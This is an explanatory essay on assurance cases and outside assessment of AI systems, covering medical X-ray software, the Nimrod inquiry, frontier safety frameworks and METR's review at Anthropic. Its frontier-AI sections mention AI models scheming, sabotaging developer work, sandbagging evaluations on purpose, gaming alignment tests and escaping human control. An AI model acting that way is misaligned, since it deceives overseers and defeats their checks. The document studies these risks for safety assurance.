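The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), written by a committee of the US National Academies, instead proposed letting developers use any method, provided they make explicit claims and give evidence for them. A claim must state the properties the system will have, the assumptions about its surroundings and, preferably, a numerical level of dependability. Outsiders must be able to check the argument, and as a rule of thumb, checking it should cost no more than a tenth of what building it cost.

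The committee considered a good process insufficient to establish dependability, because "even an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software". Developers still need process records for narrower purposes, such as showing that the software they deployed is the software they tested.

A checklist for the X-ray software might include "tested on independent data", and a trial on 300 films would satisfy that item. In an assurance case, the same trial has to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and a reader who knows the formula for failure-free tests can see that 300 films are too few. One advantage of checklists is that two assessors will usually agree on whether a document exists, while they may well disagree on whether an argument is convincing.

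### A small case for the X-ray software

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) works through a case for a system that engineers have tested on random demands, as they do for some nuclear systems. The same pattern suits the X-ray software. The top claim is that version 5, at its cautious setting, misses at most 1 in 1,000 urgent films at this hospital, with 99% confidence. It rests on five smaller claims, all invented for this example.

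| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software read 4,603 successive urgent films without a miss | Test log |
| Those films are a fair sample of the ones the hospital will receive, and were new to the network | Hospital archive, maker's film lists |
| The labels are right | Two radiologists read every film |
| The version in use is the version tested | Release records |
| Nothing else could make the result misleading | Review of the ways in which such tests go wrong |

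The passed tests must be successive because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The last claim is the hardest to support, but without it the top claim could be false even if the other four were true.

Suppose a reviewer now raises a defeater about the labels. The two radiologists saw only the films. If a nodule was so faint that both overlooked it, the film was not listed as urgent, and the software's failure to flag it did not count as a miss. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater because it removes a reason to think the software is good without giving evidence that it is bad. The hospital can respond by checking the patients' later scans and diagnoses. If these reveal ten more urgent films and the software missed six of them, the miss rate in the test rises from zero to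 1.3 in 1,000, and the case fails. If they reveal none, the hospital has answered the defeater and can add the follow-up to its evidence.

The second defeater is a report from another hospital, where version 5 missed 3 of 800 urgent films. This is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence that the top claim is false. Software exactly at the limit would miss three or more of 800 films only about 5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. If the other hospital used the default setting, its report doesn't contradict the claim, but the case then needs another smaller claim, that nobody can change the setting here without approval. If the other hospital had the same setting and similar patients and machines, this hospital should withdraw its claim until it knows more.

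### Weighing one piece of evidence

Evidence can fit a claim and still be nearly worthless, because it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare how likely the evidence $e$ would be if the claim $c$ were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they mention is

$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \text{not } c)}$$

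The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. The table applies it to the claim that a product is good, using the invented figures from earlier. In those figures, good products miss 0.5 in 1,000 urgent films and poor ones miss 5 in 1,000, while 60% of good makers and 50% of poor ones hold a management certificate.

| Evidence | Probability if the product is good | Probability if it is poor | Measure |
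|---|---|---|---|
| Management certificate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| No misses in 300 urgent films | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| No misses in 4,603 urgent films | 0.10 | 1 in 10 billion | Almost 1 |

Passing the long test is nearly conclusive evidence that a product is good, because a poor product would almost never pass. Even a good product would usually fail it. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating the measure in most real cases, where the probabilities would be guesses. They think asking the question informally is often enough to expose weak evidence.

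### Why evidence is hard to add up

Two pieces of evidence may share a mistake. Suppose a hospital thinks a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product always passes a certain kind of test, and a poor one passes 20% of the time. The hospital should be 83% confident that the product is good after one pass, and 96% confident after two passes in independent tests.

Now suppose both tests use labels from the same radiologists, with a 10% chance that these labels completely hide a poor product's misses. A poor product still passes a single test 20% of the time, but it passes both about 11% of the time instead of 4%. After two passes the hospital should be only 90% confident, and further tests with the same labels could never raise its confidence above 91%. For the same reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering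 what could make several pieces of it wrong at once.

Different kinds of evidence can also depend on the same mistake. A program may pass its tests and be proved to meet its specification. If the testers judged the results against that specification, an error in it would undermine both the tests and the proof.

Engineers faced this problem with the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear station. They had records of the development process, extensive tests, and an analysis of the code with MALPAS, a tool that examines a program without running it. Littlewood reports that this was the largest analysis of its type ever attempted, but it could not handle some of the most complex code. Nobody had a sound way to calculate how much this analysis should add to the evidence from tests that did not match the frequencies of real demands. The experts informally agreed on 1 failure in 1,000 demands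 instead of the 1 in 10,000 first required, but their judgement did not provide a method for assessing other systems.

Researchers have tried to replace such judgements with calculation. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for quantifying the confidence that an assurance case deserves. They got implausible results from every proposal by altering the proposers' own examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own method is simpler. If the top claim follows strictly from the smaller claims, and these are independent, the assessor multiplies the confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each of the five claims about the X-ray software, the result is 77%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each claim and subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a minimum of 75%, whether or not the claims are independent. With twenty claims at 95%, multiplying gives 36% and the cautious method gives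 a minimum of zero. Real cases have far more than twenty claims.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers could easily achieve high reliability by combining separately written programs if those programs failed independently. Two programs that each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands would then fail together on only 1 in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million inputs. Most of the programs rarely failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently.

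One reason was that different programmers made similar mistakes. Littlewood describes another, which applies even if programmers have nothing in common: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two X-ray networks from different makers each miss 8 in 1,000 urgent films. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same film 0.064 times in 1,000. But suppose all the misses fall on the hardest 2% of films, and each network misses 40% of those. Then, even if the networks err independently on each hard film, both miss

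$$0.02 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.0032$$

of urgent films, or 3.2 in 1,000. The second network has more than halved the miss rate, but the pair is still well over the hospital's limit.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that groups of three programs deciding by majority were, on average, considerably more reliable than single programs, so the experiment was not an argument against using several programs. But to find out how much more reliable a particular group is, engineers generally have to test it as if it were one system, which takes as long as testing any other system to the same target.

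### Guards that might be perfect

Pairing a complex system with a simple guard makes a strict reliability claim easier to support. If the complex system A fails once in 10,000 demands and the guard B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, an assessor can credit the pair with one failure in a million demands, as in Littlewood's calculation for a main system and its backup. Showing this at 99% confidence by testing the pair would take about 4.6 million failure-free demands, but testing A alone to its own target takes about 46,000. Proof and analysis can support the claim about B if B is simple enough.

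The calculation assumes that A's failures are independent of B's imperfection. That is plausible, because B either has a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives, but the assessor's estimates for A and B may still depend on each other. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the requirements for both parts are badly written. With bad requirements, A fails on 9.1 in 10,000 demands and B has a 9.1% chance of being imperfect. With good requirements, the figures are 0.1 in 10,000 and 0.1%. The averages are still 1 in 10,000 and 1%, but the limit for the pair rises from 1 failure per million demands to about 8.

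Burns and Littlewood think engineers can avoid this dependence for at least one type of failure, a missed deadline. They would time A's software by running it, and use models of B's code and processor to calculate the longest time B's software could take. A wrong figure in the processor manual could spoil the calculation for B without affecting the measurements of A.

A guard can be simple if it relies on a few outside measurements. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a nuclear reactor, whose guards can monitor temperatures, pressures and flows without a detailed model of the core. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a design that uses machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, because machine learning might make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify.

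This calculation doesn't help with missed findings on X-rays. A guard that catches missed collapsed lungs has to recognise collapsed lungs, so it needs its own trained network, and every such network is known to miss some. The probability that the guard is imperfect is therefore 1. If the first network misses 8 in 1,000 urgent films, the calculation gives the pair a miss rate of 8 in 1,000, no better than the first network alone. Multiplying the two miss rates instead would assume that the networks fail independently, which is the mistake Knight and Leveson exposed. The hospital would have to test both networks together on 4,603 urgent films.

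### Cases that nobody reads

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before, had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review*. According to passages quoted in *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, the safety case had taken nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Its producers widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave added in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the ministry had outsourced the work to the manufacturers, and that very few people at the aircraft's base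 knew the case existed. The manufacturers had left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave thought many military safety cases had similar faults. Consultants wrote long documents to justify their invoices and argued that the equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be, and the documents then went unused. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard much the same criticism. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents called "risk cases", with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. But he wanted to keep the method, which he called "invaluable" when people use it properly.

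Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 addresses the danger that authors see only what supports their claim. It requires them to search for defeaters and record each one with its answer. They may accept the top claim only when nobody can think of a credible doubt that would change the conclusion, and they must deliberately accept any minor doubts that remain. A separate team can write a countercase, an argument that the claim is false. For the Nimrod, a countercase might have started from the aircraft's history of fuel leaks, the 400-degree pipes nearby and the lack of any fire suppression in that part of the fuselage. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed, so the team would have had no reason to write hundreds of pages.

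The method doesn't ensure an honest search. A team that already believes its aircraft is safe can record only weak defeaters and answer them all. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers often document defeaters poorly and track them inconsistently, which could let the engineers game an audit.

Another danger is that AI can write a coherent assurance case that nobody involved understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever approves a system should have to explain the argument, predict what would follow if parts of it changed, and state what they don't understand. The researchers have designed tests for this but not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

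### Safety cases for frontier AI

By late 2025, twelve developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had published safety frameworks. A framework states how a company will identify and control severe risks, whereas a safety case argues that a particular system is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%.

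The scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is a problem for safety cases because "safe enough" has no exact meaning without that definition. Many commitments were also optional in practice because they used phrases such as "may consider". *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported that a separate index from the Future of Life Institute found the largest companies had since weakened key commitments.

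The frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases, but few full ones are public. Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the argument, a model would need both stealth as good as the best humans' and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities, and the lack of either would be enough to establish the claim.

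*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining this safety case using Assurance 2.0. They praised its clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found serious gaps. The case didn't define "severe harm", and it didn't make clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to one research team or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

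The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update got past ordinary checks and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. This accident shows that one bad change can do enormous damage, though not that a scheming model could succeed. Such a model might only need to make its change look routine.

They considered the tests moderate evidence that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. One reason was that nobody had ruled out that the model had done badly on purpose. They gave no numerical confidence, partly because the tests overlapped. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had already found numbers hard to justify for an argument about cyberattacks, although trying to produce them improved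 the argument.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. If it was research, some of their criticisms matter less. Outsiders could not have found these gaps if the company had published only its conclusion.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the broader complaint that people writing frontier safety cases usually start once the model exists and look for reasons to release it, whereas engineers in older industries start with the hazards and let them shape the design. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because none crashed in testing. Feakins et al. fear a return to "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for what went wrong with the Nimrod. AI developers can apply some of this advice, for example by changing a model's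 training to limit its knowledge of weapons, but they will find it harder to predict what else such a change does to the model.

Frontier developers also make little use of guards in their published plans. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards in any company or national framework they examined. The companies relied mainly on testing and adjusting the model itself, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

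Customers could add their own safeguards, but they would also need evidence about the model itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues considered a hypothetical robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for machines that work beside people. They concluded that such customers need a safety case for the model to include in the safety case for the whole product, and that frontier developers do not currently supply one.

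## Who assesses AI systems and what they can see

The company that makes an AI system usually also writes its test logs, film lists and safety case. A hospital that doubts these records can ask an outsider to check them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for outside checks. Developers don't fully understand the risks their systems create for others, and a company in a hurry to release may press its safety team to narrow a review or sign off early. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

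The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading AI companies, agrees that outsiders can bring independence and specialised knowledge. It adds that they can't replace internal teams, who know the systems best.

Before a hospital relies on an outside assessor's report about its X-ray software, five premises have to be true:

1. The assessor is independent and gains nothing from a favourable result.
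2. The assessor may choose what to examine.
3. The assessor is competent to judge it.
4. The assessor sees enough of the system and of the company's records.
5. The assessor may publish bad news.

### Who pays

The French breast-implant maker PIP chose and paid its own notified body, TÜV Rheinland, as European law allowed. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. The case doesn't establish whether the payment was to blame, because an unpaid inspector who never opened an implant would probably also have missed the industrial silicone inside.

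Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Certain factories there had to hire a private audit firm every year to measure their pollution. The researchers changed this arrangement for about half of a group of 473 factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors more for accurate readings.

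Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements.

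Some AI assessors refuse payment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, took no money from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

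Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between jobs at a developer and its auditor. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI, which would benefit if audits became more common.

### What New York's auditors examine

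A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor's main task is a calculation. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women to the next round. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is

$$\frac{0.15}{0.20} = 0.75$$

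The auditor calculates the same ratio for racial and ethnic groups. The law sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool whatever its ratio. The required calculation does not cover age or disability. It also does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1.

Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, since an employer whose managers make the final decision may conclude that it has nothing to post. An outsider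 can't tell that employer from one that is ignoring the law.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, cites the New York law as a warning. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The American advocacy group's earlier report, *Assessing AI* (2025), argued that assessors need freedom both in what they investigate and in how they describe their findings.

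A narrow scope can make an accurate report useless to the hospital. In the invented example from the beginning, the X-ray software does far worse on small, half-hidden findings than on large ones. A maker who lets the assessor test the software only on large findings will get an accurate report of 0.2 misses in 1,000.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

New York also offers an example of how an assessor's competence can affect the findings. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement of its hiring law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. Some of the difference may be due to care rather than skill, but a reader who saw only the city's review would have greatly underestimated the number of possible cases.

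Assessors of AI need an unusual mix of skills. To assess the X-ray software, a team must be able to read chest films and understand why 300 of them are too few. An auditor trained to check management procedures may be unable to do either.

It sometimes helps assessors to know how a particular kind of evidence goes wrong. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic issued in February and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and pointed out that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by about 19%.

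Nobody has settled what training an AI assessor should have. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with an "auditor of auditors" above it, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and tested how much an assessor can see when a company cooperates. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

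Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released, and got more access than it had expected. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a factor above two considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was not false, but readers could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

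METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale for describing how much an audit of this kind can establish. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
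- Level 2 requires more non-public information, relies less on what the company says, and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

METR's access at Anthropic was deep enough for Level 2 in some respects, but the assessment covered only one subject. METR also relied on records that the company supplied, so it probably could not have ruled out a determined attempt to mislead it. Assessors can report such limits more easily with the scale. Without it, "an independent assessor found" could describe anything from a two-day review of promotional material to three months of work with the company's engineers.

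### Bad news with the evidence removed

METR was able to publish conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

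Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it might speed up what METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also protect the company commercially, and outsiders can't tell which were necessary. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

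Some of the benchmark analysis was not redacted. METR estimated that scores on one index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can see from this range that the evidence is loose, and would give it less weight than a bare statement that the rate of progress had doubled, but they can't judge the redacted evidence in this way.

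Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies publish shortened reports while the board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full one. This might work for a frontier developer, but it would not help a hospital much. If the published report called the X-ray software's miss rate "acceptable" and kept the number confidential, the hospital could not compare it with 1 in 1,000.

### Promises and laws

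On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for frontier models. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

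The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also summed up its terms as self-policing.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a gap in the third layer. The accord doesn't say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. The criticism still seems right, because the accord currently lets a company have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them and call the result independent.

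Three American states have gone further, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised lawmakers on these measures, so it is not neutral. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and regulates what auditors may see and what developers must publish. California is setting up a register of AI auditors and will bar anyone not on it from offering audits. A companion law requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors.

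The California and Virginia measures concern independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check whether a developer meets stated requirements. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June draft before Congress, includes a similar idea in its part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats assurance mainly as an industry for Britain to develop. It counts more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up only a small part of that market. The government, which has since left office, planned to bring experts together to draft a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assessors need.

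The table compares these schemes on the five premises.

| Premise | What the schemes provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The accord and Illinois both call for an independent assessor | The accord doesn't define independence |
| Choice of what to examine | The authors of the four assurance levels want auditors to set their own criteria | The accord's assessor checks the controls that the company already has |
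| Competence | California will register auditors, Virginia is studying licences, and Britain planned a skills framework | Agreed standards for judging an auditor's work |
| Access | Illinois has rules on access, and the assurance levels describe how much an auditor saw | The two highest levels are not yet feasible |
| Publishing bad news | Illinois has rules on publication | Under the accord, reports go to a committee of the company's own board |

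Illinois covers the most premises by law. The accord covers the most important companies, but leaves most of the details to them.

None of this ensures that anyone acts on a bad report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined another American proposal, under which a government centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore mean little unless the centre had enough staff to finish on time. The institute also questioned the plan to build a private industry of assessors from scratch because, with only about five frontier companies to assess, a government body might be faster and more independent. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because they doubt that governments will have enough expertise or move quickly enough.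 Both arguments depend on whether a government can hire and keep the right people, and the present evidence does not settle that.

In September the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most serious risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An early version of one of the Californian bills illustrates the last danger. It would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries, so an assessor's approval of a product could have left people injured by it worse off.

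### Honest reports of weak evidence

Suppose all five premises are true. What the hospital gains can be calculated in a simple case. Say it thinks a product is equally likely to be good, missing 0.5 in 1,000 urgent films, or poor, missing 5 in 1,000. An assessor tests the product and reports no misses. If there had been any, there is a chance $h$ that the report would have hidden them, because the maker paid for it, chose the films or edited the text. Let $g$ be the chance that a good product really gets through the test without a miss, and $b$ the same chance for a poor one. The hospital's confidence that the product is good should then be

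$$\frac{g + (1-g)h}{g + (1-g)h + b + (1-b)h}$$

| Chance that the report would hide misses | Confidence after a clean report on 300 films | Confidence after a clean report on 4,603 films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 74% | 66% |
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 52% |
| Certain | 50% | 50% |

Dishonest reporting undermines the longer test more than the short one. Even a good product usually fails the longer test, so a clean report is quite likely to be false. With a 1 in 10 chance of concealment, the longer test is less useful to the hospital than the short one. Independent assessment is therefore most valuable where an honest test could have provided strong evidence.

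The top row of the table shows that 300 films can make the hospital at most 79% confident, even if the assessor is completely honest. The hospital would need more films to raise that figure. It would not rise if a second assessor checked the same 300 films and agreed.

METR encountered this limit at Anthropic. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR reported the figure but treated it as very loose evidence. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations, and even Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it. After eleven weeks of access, METR still had a range from 1.3 to 3.

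Assessors have even less evidence about some risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* similarly argues that evaluations in general often fail to measure what assessors want them to. An independent assessor can usefully point out these problems in public, but can't supply the missing method.

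The hospital is in a better position because it can define which films are urgent, and a competent assessor can count how many of them the software misses. With enough films and the freedom to choose the tests, the assessor could determine whether the software meets the limit, at least for the version and patients tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about a fast-changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

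## What happens after approval

A hospital that has good evidence about its X-ray software still has to decide how long to rely on it. Suppose an honest assessor tested version 5 on 4,603 urgent films and found no misses, so the hospital bought it. Within a year, any of these things might happen:

- The maker retrains the network on 50,000 more films and releases version 6.
- The software uses another company's general-purpose AI model to read the doctor's referral note, and that company replaces the model without telling anyone.
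- The hospital buys a new X-ray machine and leaves the software alone.

### When a changed system is still the same system

The EU AI Act, whose duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on sale that was not foreseen in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the maker planned and the original assessment covered do not count. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) points out that the Act's preamble treats a substantially modified system as a new system.

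Version 6 could therefore legally be the same system or a new one, depending on what the maker wrote years earlier. If the original assessment covered the retraining, version 6 needs no new assessment. Otherwise, it needs one if the retraining affects compliance, and the maker will usually have to test version 6 to find out.

The supplier's new model was not in the maker's plan, so it is a substantial modification if it affects compliance, even though the maker may not know about it. The Act requires the maker and supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs, and the maker could use this agreement to demand notice of updates. The hospital can also run the same 300 archived cases through the software every night. If the software normally gives identical scores, any difference shows that something has changed, though not whether the software has become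 worse. If the scores vary at random, the hospital has to compare averages over many runs and could miss a small change.

Buying an X-ray machine does not seem to meet the definition, because the software stays the same. It can still put the hospital's use outside the software's intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use that the maker states. This happens if the instructions list compatible machines and the new one isn't among them. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines make providers responsible for describing the intended purpose clearly. If the instructions specify only "digital chest X-rays", the software's legal status stays the same even if it misses twice as many urgent films with the new machine.

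Ferrario proposes a stricter test, adapted from the philosophy of artefacts. A system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements it is supposed to meet, such as accuracy and fairness) and its "trustworthiness level" (how well it meets them). One of his examples is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider repeatedly retrains it overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, and the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, but the doctors find the explanations useless and no longer consider it the same system. By Ferrario's test they are right, unless the original documents provided for these changes.

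This test would also cover the new X-ray machine, because unchanged software that starts to miss more films has a lower trustworthiness level. However, Ferrario combines all the requirements into a single level, so better explanations could offset a rise in missed films. Taken literally, the test also counts software as a new system whenever it improves.

Whether two things count as the same system is a poor guide to whether evidence about one applies to the other. Two copies of version 5 at different settings would probably be the same product in law, but the trial by Schalekamp and colleagues showed how much a setting can change the miss rate. EU medical-device law has a more useful test, which lets a maker use clinical data from one device to support another if the maker shows that the two are similar technically, biologically and clinically.

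### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, makers of medical devices normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let them get this permission in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews together with the original product. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects. The maker can then release each new version without another submission. Under the 2024 version of the guidance, the criteria for passing must also be set beforehand, and a plan may cover models that update themselves automatically.

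A real example is Fibresolve, software that analyses CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 recognised 34 of the 83 and version 2 recognised 37. The plan allowed version 2 to be up to 10 percentage points worse than version 1, so version 2 passed easily.

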